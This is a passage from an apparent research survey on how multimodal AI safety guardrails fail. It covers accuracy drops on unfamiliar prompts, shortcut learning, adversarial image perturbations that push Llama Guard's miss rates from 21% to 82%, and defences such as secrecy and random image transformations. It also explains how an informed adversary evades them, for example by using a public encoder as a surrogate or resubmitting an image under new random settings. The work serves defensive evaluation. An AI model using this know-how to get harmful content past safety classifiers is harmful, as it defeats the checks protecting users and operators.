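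| Guard | Drop in accuracy (points) | Miss rate, public prompts | Miss rate, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 9–10% | 64–71% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 15–16% | 56–63% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 17–18% | 50–57% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 26.2 | 78–79% | 73–81% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 47–54% |

The ranges allow for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts, and answers that Young's software couldn't read as a verdict count as misses. Llama Guard 3-8B, the text-only relative of the guard described earlier, missed nearly four in five harmful prompts in both sets, so its reported drop of 26 points almost disappears. For the three guards at the top of the table, the drop remains after the correction, and Qwen3Guard-8B's miss rate rose about sevenfold.

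Several things besides a coverage gap could explain that rise. The guards may have trained on the public prompts (contamination), in which case their public scores partly reflect memorization. Young raises this possibility but can't prove it. Young also describes the public prompts as openly harmful and the new ones as less explicit, which would make the new set harder for any guard, whatever its training data. In addition, Young wrote the new prompts in styles that seemed likely to succeed, and a few labeled "harmful" could pass for legitimate questions, so a "safe" verdict on them isn't clearly wrong.

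The sample is small as well. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is 8.2 points either way, far too small to explain the largest drops. But several of Young's kinds of prompt have only ten examples each, so their margins can reach about 31 points. The study is good evidence that some guards do much worse on unfamiliar prompts, but weak evidence about which kind is worst for any one guard.

Knowing the training data helps an adversary if a guard has memorised public prompts or learned to expect their style, because the adversary then knows what to avoid. It doesn't help if the new prompts are simply harder. At least seven of the ten guards got the same 291 prompts wrong, a fifth of the test. Shared training data would produce this overlap, but so would prompts that are difficult for every guard.

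### An image guard on other benchmarks

In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (March 2026), Piao, Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern for images. They tested QwenGuard-7B, a vision-language model fine-tuned on the LlavaGuard dataset, whose images are labelled under a single policy with nine categories. For comparison, they tested the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B without safety training, and a version of it trained on the same data as QwenGuard-7B, but by reinforcement learning instead of by imitating written answers.

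| Model | LlavaGuard's own test | UnsafeBench | SafeEditBench | General visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no safety training | 57.1 | 41.7 | 48.7 | 56.9 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 84.6 | 43.6 | 32.8 | 36.0 |
| Same data, reinforcement learning | 71.8 | 62.4 | 45.6 | 57.0 |

QwenGuard scored 84.6 on the test set for the dataset it was trained on and 43.6 on UnsafeBench, an independent collection of unsafe and safe images. The 36.0 in the last column is its average over four benchmarks of ordinary questions about pictures. This score shows that fine-tuning reduced the model's general ability, but it does not directly measure safety classification.

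Comparing QwenGuard with the untuned model is more informative. Fine-tuning added 27.5 points on LlavaGuard's own test but only about two on UnsafeBench. Of the nine kinds of unsafe content in UnsafeBench, QwenGuard improved on four, by up to 27 points, and got worse on five, by up to 19. Its final scores ranged from 3.7 to 74.2. The overall score of 43.6 would therefore be of little use to an ordinary user, and an informed adversary would choose the kind of content on which the guard scored 3.7.

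Either uneven coverage or a difference in policies would produce this pattern. UnsafeBench and LlavaGuard divide unsafe content into different categories, and an image that violates one policy may be acceptable under the other.

SafeEditBench helps to distinguish the effect of unfamiliar images from that of unfamiliar rules. Piao and colleagues built it from LlavaGuard's own test images. They used an image editor to remove the unsafe part of each picture, leaving the rest almost unchanged, and had people label the pairs under five new policies. QwenGuard scored only 32.8, even though the scenes came from the source most familiar to it. Piao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the annotation style and policy assumptions of the training data. The benchmark has only 62 pairs, and some of its policies deliberately contradict common sense, so it is a better measure of how rigidly a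 guard applies its old rules than of how it would perform under a realistic new policy.

The bottom row of the table shows why it is hard to infer a guard's weaknesses from its training data alone. A model trained with reinforcement learning on the same examples as QwenGuard scored almost 19 points higher on UnsafeBench. In Biggio and Roli's notation, the two models share $D$ but differ in $f$. An adversary who knows only the data can tell where training examples were scarce, but not how much that scarcity hurt the guard's performance.

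### Shortcuts and annotation style

An adversary who knows the training data can see which kinds of content are rare and also which shortcuts a classifier could have learned in place of the policy. A shortcut is a feature that separates safe from unsafe examples in the training data but has nothing to do with harm. For example, if every harmless picture in a collection came from the same website, a classifier could label them correctly from the site's image format without understanding their content. OmniGuard's harmless training pairs all came from one source, so it could have learned such a shortcut, although nobody has shown that it did.

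Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, trace the problem to the way developers train most guard models. The model learns to predict one word, the verdict, and any rule that separates the two classes in the training data is good enough for that. Nothing in the objective makes the model account for the rest of the text. Their alternative, a text guard called LLaDA-Guard, compares how well it can reconstruct the text $x$ under each label:

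$$s(x) = \log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe}).$$

A positive score means "unsafe". Because every word contributes to the two probabilities, a single telling feature should carry less weight.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how far ordinary tests overrate text classifiers of OmniGuard's general type when the classifiers can use shortcuts. Fomin combined 18 collections containing about 105,000 prompts. Eleven contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so anything that identified a prompt as coming from one of these eleven also gave away its label.

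The main measure was AUC, the chance that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. When the training and test prompts came from the same collections, a classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.996. Fomin then left out one collection at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the one left out. AUC fell to 0.912, so the share of malicious-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four base models, AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

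Shortcuts were certainly available. A separate classifier could tell which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. To see whether the safety classifier relied on such cues, Fomin took its 50 most influential features and checked how their weights changed as each collection was left out:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on all collections, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without collection $i$. A value near 1 means the feature is useful whichever collections are present. Fomin counted features scoring below 0.5 as shortcuts. These made up 28% of the top features for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for the larger Gemma-3-27B. Stricter or looser cut-offs gave shares from 14% to 56%.

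Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features replaced them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the drop. According to *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026), a stronger case would need to show that a simple cue predicts the labels, that the guard's verdicts follow the cue, and that changing the cue alone changes the verdict. Fomin has strong evidence that cues are available but weak evidence that they drive verdicts. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) comes closer to meeting this standard for text guards. It found that guards with imbalanced training data were the most sensitive to a misleading cue, while guards trained on a different dataset were much less sensitive.

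A new benchmark doesn't always expose shortcuts, because it may contain the same ones as the training data. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found that training sets and supposedly independent test sets for question answering shared many shortcuts. Guard developers reuse a fairly small number of public collections, so the same could easily happen with safety benchmarks.

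Annotation style can also give an adversary clues. Annotators have to settle cases that the written policy leaves open, and a guard learns their habits along with the policy. In an extreme test of this, Piao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on labels from a policy that permits every image, then gave it four stricter policies to apply. It called everything safe under all of them, so the labels had completely overridden the instructions. Reinforcement learning on the same labels changed the model's scores under the stricter policies only slightly. For a real guard, the labels show where the line between safe and unsafe falls in practice, which may differ from the published policy. Singh and colleagues accepted this risk when NVIDIA released the training data for Nemotron 3.5.

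An adversary who knows all the training data but not the encoder can list a classifier's likely gaps without knowing which of them are real. In Fomin's tests, two classifiers were trained without one collection of malicious prompts. The classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B still caught 98.9% of that collection, while the one built on a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none of it.

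## Testing a guardrail against an informed adversary

An adversary who can list a guardrail's likely gaps, or calculate where its encoder is weak, may still do little better than one who lacks this knowledge and simply keeps trying. To measure how much the knowledge helps, an evaluator has to compare adversaries who differ only in what they know.

### Measuring the knowledge gap

Suppose two testers get the same 100 unsafe images, the same perturbation budget and the same computing time. One has the guard's weights, while the other can only submit images and read the verdicts. The guard's threshold stays where it is, so its false-alarm rate can't drift between the two tests. If $M_0$ is the miss rate on the unaltered images, then

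$$M_{\text{informed}} - M_0 = (M_{\text{uninformed}} - M_0) + (M_{\text{informed}} - M_{\text{uninformed}}).$$

$M_{\text{uninformed}} - M_0$ is the rise in miss rate that a tester can cause without inside knowledge, and $M_{\text{informed}} - M_{\text{uninformed}}$ is the knowledge gap. If the miss rate is 20% on unaltered images, 35% for the uninformed tester and 70% for the informed one, the total rise is 50 percentage points, and knowledge accounts for 35 of them. Keeping the weights secret could then prevent at most those 35 points, whereas a more robust encoder might also reduce the other 15.

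Knowledge of the unsafe training distribution needs a different test, because it helps an attacker choose which content to submit. The knowledge is useless if both testers have to use the same images, so they should each pick, say, 50 from a large shared pool of unsafe images and submit them unaltered. In the earlier example of a guard that is weak on one kind of content out of ten, randomly picked images would get through 8.7% of the time and images of the weak kind 60% of the time, a gap of 51 points. An evaluator could also test all four combinations (encoder known or not, training data known or not) to see whether having both kinds of knowledge helps an attacker much more than having one.

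*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes this kind of comparison, long before multimodal guardrails existed. The evaluator tests a classifier against an adversary with one level of knowledge, then repeats the test at other levels. The paper lists five things an adversary may know: the training data, the features, the algorithm, the parameters and feedback from the deployed classifier. Biggio and Roli's later notation covers the first four.

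One evasion test used detectors of malicious PDF files, each trained on 500 files. One simulated adversary knew everything about the detector except its training set. A second knew only the features and the learning algorithm, and built a surrogate from 100 files labelled by the detector. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 0.5%, the second adversary evaded detection only slightly less often than the first.

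Both adversaries knew the feature representation, which corresponds to a guardrail's encoder. The small gap therefore shows that knowing the parameters added little for someone who already had the features, but the test doesn't measure how much knowing the features helped. The detectors were also simple. They used counts of about 100 keywords, and 100 labelled files are enough to reconstruct much of such a detector. The closest parallel among guardrails is a design like OmniGuard's, which puts a small classifier on top of a public model. Hiding only the classifier may not protect such a guardrail much, though confirming that would require a test on images.

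For multimodal guards, the closest result to a measured gap comes from Shi and colleagues, who found that false alarms induced on one guard rarely transferred to others. But they didn't try to make the false alarms transfer, so the comparison did not involve equal effort on both sides.

### Tests that take the defence into account

An informed tester's miss rate means little if the tester doesn't use the information. An adaptive test is an evaluation in which the tester knows the defence and designs the test against it. A test that ignores the defence tends to overstate safety, because any miss rate found by testing is only a lower bound. If $A$ is the set of all strategies within the budget, and $M(a)$ is the miss rate under strategy $a$, then

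$$M(a) \le \max_{a' \in A} M(a').$$

An operator would like to know the right-hand side, but nobody can try every strategy. A strategy that worked on older guards may fail on a new one only because the new one is built differently, while a strategy the tester never tried would succeed.

Some defences make this problem worse by interfering with the calculation that an informed tester relies on. For example, a defence can make the score almost flat around each image without moving the decision boundary any further away. The score's derivatives then no longer point towards the boundary, so a tester who relies on them will report a low miss rate even though the weak points are all still there. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this gradient masking in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing such defences. They advise testers to assume that the adversary knows how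 the defence works, and consider non-adaptive tests "of very limited utility".

Random trials are no substitute for testing against an adversary who can calculate where a fault lies. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion.

The guide also describes checks that can expose a weak test. The miss rate should rise with the budget and approach 100% when the budget is unlimited. A tester with full access should do better than random noise, and better than one who develops changes on a surrogate and then applies them to the guardrail. If the surrogate method works better, making the knowledge gap negative, the informed tester has probably made poor use of the access. Carlini and colleagues recommend making these comparisons input by input, since an average can hide cases where the weaker method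 succeeded and the stronger one failed.

Even adaptive tests can overstate how robust a defence is. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already been tested adaptively, and found every one weaker than claimed. A good result therefore depends on how hard the testers tried to break the defence, which is difficult to judge from a published miss rate. A mathematical proof avoids this difficulty because it covers every strategy within a stated attack budget.

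Testing on unfamiliar attacks also differs from adaptive testing. Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* that FlowGuard, a detector trained only on ordinary inputs, cut the success rates of attacks it had not seen from over 90% to under 15%. Those figures alone don't show how well it would do against an attacker who had studied it.

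### Meta's test of Llama Guard 3 Vision

In November 2024, Chi and colleagues at Meta published an early developer-run test of a multimodal guard, in the same paper that introduced the guard. They gave a simulated adversary full access to the guard and to the model's unsafe reply, which a real adversary usually wouldn't see because the guard would block it. The adversary changed only the images in 100 harmful conversations, trying to make the guard label each conversation safe.

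| Largest change to each colour value | Misses when judging the prompt | Misses when judging the reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 6% |
| 8/255 | 70% | 22% |
| 128/255 | 82% | 27% |
| 255/255 (no limit) | 82% | 27% |

The guard caught 79 of the 100 harmful prompts before any alteration and 30 after an alteration of 8/255, so its miss rate rose from 21% to 70%. With 100 conversations, the margin of error on the 70% figure is about 9 points either way, far too small to explain the rise. The 21% is well below the guard's 37.7% miss rate on Meta's full test set, so these prompts were probably easier than average for it.

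The test did not include a less informed adversary, so it can't separate how much of the 49-point rise came from knowledge and how much from effort. Someone without the weights might have achieved most of the rise or very little of it. A further test could give a tester only the public base model, Llama 3.2, with the same conversations, budget and computing time. If the miss rate still came close to 70%, the public encoder alone would be enough for an adversary, and keeping a fine-tuned guard's weights private would achieve little. Testing with random noise of the same size would show how many verdicts flip without any knowledge of the model.

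The miss rate levels off at 82%, even though the largest budget allows any image. By the check in Carlini and colleagues' guide, this is a reason to suspect that a stronger attack was possible. Alternatively, because the tester controlled only the image, some prompts may be so clearly harmful that no image would change the verdict. Meta's figures don't distinguish between these explanations, so it is safest to treat 82% as the minimum miss rate.

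Chi and colleagues regard their results as a reasonable upper bound on the guard's weakness in practice, because few real adversaries would know as much. Their reasoning about knowledge is fair, but they used only one method for altering images, and a better method with the same access could raise the miss rates. They also report only the guard's ordinary safe-or-unsafe output, so it is unclear how many of the altered images a stricter threshold would have caught, or how many more false alarms it would have caused.

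### Why judging the reply held up better

When the guard judged the reply instead of the prompt, even unlimited changes to the image raised misses only to 27%. Chi and colleagues explain that the verdict then rests mainly on the reply, while the altered image is in the prompt. As a simplification, treat the score as a sum of two parts:

$$s = s_{\text{prompt}} + s_{\text{reply}}.$$

The adversary controls only $s_{\text{prompt}}$. Suppose the most effective image possible lowers it by 0.6. If a reply's wording would otherwise put the total more than 0.6 above the threshold, the guard will flag it however well the adversary knows the encoder. A real guard mixes the contributions of prompt and reply more thoroughly, but a similar limit on the image's effect would explain why the miss rate stopped at 27%.

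Meta's tests on another 100 harmful conversations, without images, support this explanation. Changes to the user's message raised misses from 4% to 72% when the guard judged the prompt, but only from 16% to 30% when it judged the reply. When the tester could also alter the reply, misses reached 75%. The guard therefore does better on replies because the adversary doesn't write them and would have to get the model to produce the altered text, not because it is inherently better at judging them.

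Judging replies can also reduce false alarms. Li and Zhan (2026) argue in *Safe Responses Matter* that a guard given only the prompt has to treat each request as if the model will give the worst reply, so it blocks requests that the model would have refused or answered with a suitable warning.

Their own guard, OutGuard, is meant to judge the coming reply before the model finishes writing it. The model produces a vector $h_i$ for each token of the reply at every layer, and OutGuard has a small classifier for each layer. The classifier first combines the vectors into one:

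$$z = \sum_i a_i h_i.$$

A harmful reply also contains many harmless words, so the classifier learns to give more weight to the tokens that matter most, with the weights $a_i$ summing to 1. Li and Zhan label a training example unsafe only if the model's reply was harmful, so a refusal of a harmful request counts as safe. They keep the layers whose classifiers perform well on validation data and take a majority vote among those classifiers.

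An early verdict may give up some of the protection seen in Meta's test. OutGuard's vectors come from the same model that processed the image, so an altered image can affect them directly. If a guard reads only the finished text, the image can influence the verdict only by changing what the model writes. But that guard also lacks the context of the picture, which can determine whether a reply such as "You can buy it at any hardware shop" is harmless.

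Meta advises operators to check both prompts and replies. Harmful conversations would then have to pass the reply check, so if the measured rates held, at most 22% would pass both checks at 8/255. The figure would probably be lower, since the same image would have to defeat both, but Chi and colleagues didn't test the combination. A harmless exchange could set off either check, so at the false-alarm rates from Meta's full test set, between 5.2% and 6.8% of harmless exchanges would be flagged at least once.

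For safety-critical applications, Chi and colleagues suggest limiting the use of images or adding a text-only guard. They also recommend adversarial training and a filter that flags improbable wording in text. They warn that a more sophisticated adversary could probably get past the filter, and that none of these measures makes a system impenetrable.

A limited search found no comparable developer-run test of a guard released in 2025 or 2026, but it did not cover every developer or each guard's full documentation, so such tests may exist. The same questions apply to the newer guards. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 4 has the same vision encoder as Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, two of Meta's general models, so anyone who has downloaded either model also has the guard's encoder. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) explains that Nemotron 3.5 returns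 separate labels for the prompt and the reply. Its users can therefore easily follow Meta's advice to check both, and testing both labels would show whether the reply label is again the steadier one.

### Separating the guard's refusals from the model's

The model behind a guard may also refuse harmful requests, which can hide a change in the guard's performance. Suppose the guard's miss rate rises from 21% to 70%, as in Meta's test, and the model refuses 90% of the harmful requests that reach it. The share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer then rises only from 2.1% to 7%.

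Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, describe a simple way to separate the two. When a guard blocks a request, the system returns a fixed refusal message and never passes the request to the model, so each refusal comes from either the guard or the model, never both. The evaluator counts the guard's blocks by searching the replies for that exact message. A language model then judges which of the remaining replies are refusals. The guard's share is

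$$\frac{\text{guard blocks}}{\text{guard blocks} + \text{model refusals}}.$$

The match has to be exact, because a search for similar wording would count the model's own refusals as the guard's. Evaluators can apply the method to old experiments if they kept the replies.

The share of refusals that come from the guard can differ greatly between systems that look similarly safe. Zhang and colleagues put two different guards in front of the same model and sent each system 100 harmful requests. The first system refused all 100, and its guard produced 99 of those refusals. The second system refused 91, but none of those refusals came from its guard, which read only text while the harmful content was in an image.

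A guard that accounts for a high share of refusals may not have prevented much harm, since the model might have refused the same requests anyway. Zhang and colleagues therefore also run the model without a guard. Suppose a model alone refuses 70 of 100 harmful requests. With a guard installed, the guard blocks 60 and the model refuses 35 of the remaining 40. The guard accounts for 63% of the refusals, but installing it added only 25.

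The evaluator also needs to measure how often the guardrail refuses harmless requests. In one set of tests on Google's Gemini models, the defence with the best safety figures refused 74 to 100% of harmless requests.

An evaluator can also accidentally inflate the share of attacks a guard blocks. Some test collections store the plain wording of a harmful request next to the disguised version an adversary would send. Zhang and colleagues found that a text guard blocked 98 out of 100 requests when given the plain wording, but only 28 to 30 when given the disguised versions, as in real use. A fair test therefore has to fix what the adversary knows and also give the guard only what it would receive in use.

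Separate counts are especially useful when the guard and the model share an encoder, as Llama Guard 4 and Llama 4 Scout do. An image that misleads the encoder may affect both, so the model may be less likely to refuse the images that the guard misses. Multiplying the guard's miss rate by the model's usual rate of harmful answers would then underestimate the danger. The evaluator needs to count how often the model refuses the altered images that got past the guard.

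## Keeping parts of the guardrail secret or random

If knowing a guardrail's encoder or training data makes evasion easier, an operator can try to keep them secret. The operator can hide fixed parts of the guardrail, such as its weights, and can also alter each image at random before encoding it, so that nobody knows in advance exactly what the encoder will receive.

### The case for secrecy

An adversary without the guard's weights can't calculate the exact gradient of its score and has to estimate which direction to change an image. Suppose the unsafe images the guard catches have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1.2 above the threshold, and an adversary with the weights can lower each score by up to 0.6 within the perturbation budget. That adversary can get half of the images through. An adversary without the weights, whose estimated direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the best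 one, can lower each score by only 0.18 with the same budget and get 15% through.

Secrecy also forces the adversary to test images on the operator's own system, where the operator can log them, limit their number and suspend accounts. With a downloaded copy of the guard, the adversary could test millions of images without anyone noticing. Delaying the adversary by a few weeks may be enough if the operator updates the guard every month.

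Withholding information also leaves verdicts on ordinary content unchanged, whereas many other defences reduce accuracy, and operators can combine it with any of them. An operator who favours secrecy can argue that there is no reason to make an adversary's work easier, even if the secret eventually gets out.

### The case against it

Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning and consider it unreasonable to expect a defence's algorithm to stay secret, even from an adversary with no inside access.

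*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) argues that keeping a design secret usually adds little security. It describes a case of gradient masking in which input changes calculated on a surrogate model worked better than changes calculated on the model itself. Hiding a model's gradient, even perfectly, may therefore offer little protection if a surrogate has a similar one.

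Leaks can also end a guard's secrecy. Engineers, contractors and cloud providers may all handle the file containing its weights, and nobody can recall a leaked copy. If the guard runs on users' own devices, every user has a copy. The operator may not notice a leak, and would then keep relying on protection that no longer exists.

Secrecy also hinders the outside researchers who are most likely to report a fault, and it stops them more reliably than it stops adversaries because they generally respect access rules. Because QwenGuard's base model and training dataset were public, Piao and colleagues could show that fine-tuning had made the guard worse on some kinds of unsafe content. Outsiders can run only black-box tests on a closed guard, and Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness in a black-box test does not imply robustness in a white-box one, though the reverse holds.

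These objections are strong reasons not to count secrecy as evidence that a guard is safe, but weaker reasons to publish everything. An operator can share the weights only with trusted outside testers and judge the guard by how often it misses their attacks.

### What withholding each part achieves

Withholding the name of a public encoder gives little protection. Only a few are popular, so an adversary can prepare for several at once, and the guard's documentation may name the encoder. A privately trained encoder protects better, since images altered to fool one encoder often work poorly against another, but few operators can afford to train their own.

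Fine-tuned weights can be a more useful secret. A comparison in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) gives some idea of their value. The researchers built versions of LLaVA with different encoders, including the original CLIP and FARE, a version of CLIP that others had retrained to resist small changes. They scored the models' captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people. Higher scores are better, and they can exceed 100.

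The model with FARE scored about 118 on unaltered images. An adversary with that model's weights cut the score to 19 at a budget of 8/255, but images altered to mislead the model with the original CLIP only cut it to 114. An adversary with only the public encoder would therefore have achieved almost nothing. However, FARE's retraining was designed to resist such alterations, and ordinary fine-tuning might change an encoder's weak directions much less. Images altered for the FARE model did transfer to the CLIP model, cutting its score from 126 to 45.

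Hiding only a small classifier on top of a public encoder probably protects much less than hiding a fine-tuned encoder, as the PDF test by Biggio and colleagues suggests.

Withholding the training data makes a guard's coverage gaps harder to predict but doesn't close them. Developers tend to start from the same public collections, so content that is rare in those is probably rare in a private training set too. Secrecy also makes good benchmark scores harder to interpret, because outsiders can't check whether the guard was trained on the test prompts. Developers may gain more by withholding test examples, because nobody can then train a guard on them.

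The list of categories is the hardest part to hide, since operators usually publish their rules so that users can follow them. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, found that an adversary using CLIP as a surrogate could exceed 90% success against image classifiers even when CLIP had not learned some of the label names well, given a few example images of each class. An operator can still withhold which category a blocked request violated. This gives an adversary less feedback but leaves honest users guessing what they did wrong.

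### Altering each image at random

A random test-time transformation alters each uploaded image before it reaches the encoder. For each image, the software draws new random numbers that determine the change, such as how far to shift the image or how much noise to add to each pixel value. The encoder then embeds the altered copy, and the classifier runs as usual. Neither the encoder nor the classifier needs retraining.

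The software can disrupt an adversary's change by shifting the image a few pixels, because each of the adversary's steps was calculated for an exact position and now lands on a different one. If neighbouring positions were completely unrelated, the shifted steps would have no more effect than random ones, and in the earlier example of an image with 150,528 values, their effect on the score would fall from 0.59 to about 0.0015. In real images and encoders, neighbouring positions are partly related, so some of the effect survives. The objects in the picture remain recognisable because they are much larger than the shift.

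Noise must work differently, because it adds to the adversary's change without removing it. If the score were linear in the image, the noise would average out and the score would stay just as low. Noise can help only because real encoders are nonlinear, so the effect of a change depends on the image it is added to.

Malik and colleagues measured this effect in LLaVA-1.5-7B with the original CLIP encoder. Noise moved the embeddings of adversarially altered images much further than those of clean images. The movement was mostly useful, since the average cosine between the embeddings of an altered image and its clean original rose from 0.53 to 0.71 as the noise increased. With an adversarially trained encoder, the cosine was already about 0.95, so noise had little to correct and barely changed it.

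In June 2026, the same researchers reported that adding uniform or Gaussian noise could raise an unprotected model's performance from near zero to roughly that of models built to be robust. They tested captioning on two datasets and answering questions about images on four. In their strongest test at 8/255, the unprotected model averaged 1.1 CIDEr on captions, compared with 100.3 on clean images, and answered none of the questions correctly. They say that adding noise to clean images leaves performance largely intact, but they plot the results without stating an average loss. The comparison with robust models is fairly imprecise, because those models' average caption scores in that test ranged from about 7 to 44.

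This result depends on the adversary not knowing exactly what noise the software would add to an image, though the adversary did have the model's architecture, weights and gradients.

### Combining smoothing with shifts

*SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) gives more direct evidence that exact positions matter. The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 cuts each image into square patches 14 pixels wide. In one example, shifting an altered image by three pixels restored the model's correct answer, but shifting it by 14 did not. A 14-pixel shift moves whole patches without rearranging the pixels inside them, so the adversary's pattern still lines up with the patches. In tests on three model families, shifts helped least when they were exactly one or two patch widths.

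Their defence, SmoothShift, first smooths the image and then moves it:

$$\Phi(u) = T(S(u)).$$

Here $u$ is the submitted image, $S$ is a smoothing operation and $T$ is a spatial one. For each image, the software randomly picks one of three smoothing operations, one of three spatial operations and the settings for both.

Smoothing replaces each pixel with a kind of local average, which weakens fine patterns. Bilateral filtering, for example, gives a neighbouring pixel $j$ this weight in the average for pixel $i$:

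$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|p_i-p_j\|^2}{2\sigma_{\text{space}}^2}-\frac{\|u_i-u_j\|^2}{2\sigma_{\text{color}}^2}\right).$$

The positions are $p_i$ and $p_j$, the colours are $u_i$ and $u_j$, and the two $\sigma$ values control how quickly the weight falls with distance and with difference in colour. Pixels of very different colour get little weight, so the edges of objects stay sharp. Guided filtering averages more strongly in uniform areas than in detailed ones. Local similarity averaging uses only neighbours whose values are within a set distance of the original.

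The spatial operation shifts, rotates or rescales the image. Pixels shifted off one side re-enter on the other, so shifting loses no content.

Chen and colleagues gave the adversary full access to LLaVA-1.5-7B but no knowledge of the defence. The table shows CIDEr for the two captioning datasets and percentage accuracy for the two question-answering ones.

| Dataset | Clean images, no defence | Clean images, SmoothShift | Altered by 4/255, no defence | Altered by 4/255, SmoothShift |
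|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (captions) | 115.1 | 114.3 | 15.0 | 101.9 |
| Flickr30k (captions) | 82.5 | 80.1 | 8.4 | 66.2 |
| TextVQA (questions about text in images) | 48.6 | 45.8 | 10.9 | 42.4 |
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 30.3 | 69.8 |

The spatial operation contributed most of the improvement. On altered COCO images, it raised the score to 94.0 by itself, while smoothing alone raised it to 65.3. SmoothShift helped less against much larger changes, but at 32/255 it still scored 61.9 on COCO, compared with 1.7 without a defence.

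Random alterations reduced performance on clean images slightly for captioning and more for reading text. For Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, accuracy on clean TextVQA images fell from 71.1% to 66.9%. A guard might lose more accuracy than these averages, because much unsafe content consists of words in screenshots or captioned pictures. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Malik and colleagues measured a guard's verdicts in these tests. A developer would need to check whether random alterations raise the guard's miss rate or false-alarm rate on ordinary content.

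Some defences process many altered copies of an image instead of one. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) describes DBD, which uses 32 versions of each image: the original, 16 random combinations of cropping, scaling and flipping, six copies with random noise, three with fewer colour levels, three compressed as JPEGs and three filtered. Encoding all 32 takes far more computing than encoding one, and more copies don't guarantee a better result. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, DBD raised the score on altered COCO images only from 15.0 to 19.4. Averaging verdicts over many noisy copies can also support a mathematical proof of stability, but none of the results above includes such a proof.

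### Once the adversary knows about the random step

Most tests of these defences use an adversary who doesn't know the defence exists. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) calls this the standard setting and defends it as realistic, because an adversary may have the public model without knowing what an operator has added to it. Carlini and colleagues, as noted earlier, give such tests little weight. Assuming an unaware adversary is reasonable for the first weeks after an operator quietly adds a random step, but not for a defence described in a published paper.

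An adversary who knows the range of possible alterations can look for a change that works on average over the whole range. Suppose there are $K$ equally likely settings, and the best direction for each is perpendicular to all the others. The best compromise then has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with each of them. In the toy detector, the required shift grows from 0.3 to

$$0.3\sqrt{K},$$

which is 1.2 for 16 settings. Randomness therefore still costs the adversary something after they learn how it works. But the settings have to differ in their effect on the encoder. A million slightly different noise patterns may leave the best direction almost unchanged and so count as only a few settings.

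Malik and colleagues tested an adversary who knew that the defence added noise and who allowed for a range of noise that included what the defence used. The noise still raised performance from near zero to about the level of robust models. But they warn that the gains do not extend to fully white-box adversaries who adapt to the defence, and recommend noise only as a practical defence against adversaries who know less.

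Chen and colleagues ran two tests of this kind. In the first, the adversary altered images to work against a particular shift. The images did the most damage when the defence happened to use that shift, and other shifts generally weakened them. In the second, the adversary knew every operation and the range of settings, but not which setting the defence would draw. The defended model's accuracy on TextVQA was lower than against an unaware adversary, and it generally fell further as the adversary took more settings into account. It stayed above the undefended model's accuracy at both budgets tested, but this gain might shrink further against a more determined adversary.

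Relying on one kind of alteration is especially risky. *VALD* (2026) compared several defences on a measure on which clean images scored about 0.72. Random cropping alone kept the score at about 0.70 or higher against two types of adversarial image, but the score fell to 0.359 against a third type, designed to allow for cropping. Against that third type, a mixture of alterations scored 0.673. Blurring alone scored higher, at 0.707, but an operator who doesn't know which alterations the adversary has prepared for can't count on choosing the right one.

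Drawing a new setting for every submission also lets an adversary retry the same image under different settings. If an altered image gets past the guard under 10% of the settings, someone who submits it seven times has a 52% chance of getting it through at least once. Chen and colleagues drew one setting per image and kept it for every round, so they did not measure this risk. An operator can reduce the risk by limiting repeated submissions.

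An adversary who knows nothing about the random step may also overcome it by altering the image more strongly. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) found that existing test-time defences for CLIP degrade sharply as attacks strengthen, because developers usually tune the amount of correction for a narrow range of attack strengths. The paper's own defence adds a little noise to each image, then a lot, and measures how much further the embedding moves the second time. It uses the relative increase to decide whether to correct the image and how strongly.

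### Secrets that can be replaced

Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may keep a small amount of information secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an adversary cannot work it out by submitting queries. Random numbers drawn for each request meet both conditions, even if everyone knows the range they come from. A single random vector that a system adds to every output does not meet the second condition, because an adversary can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

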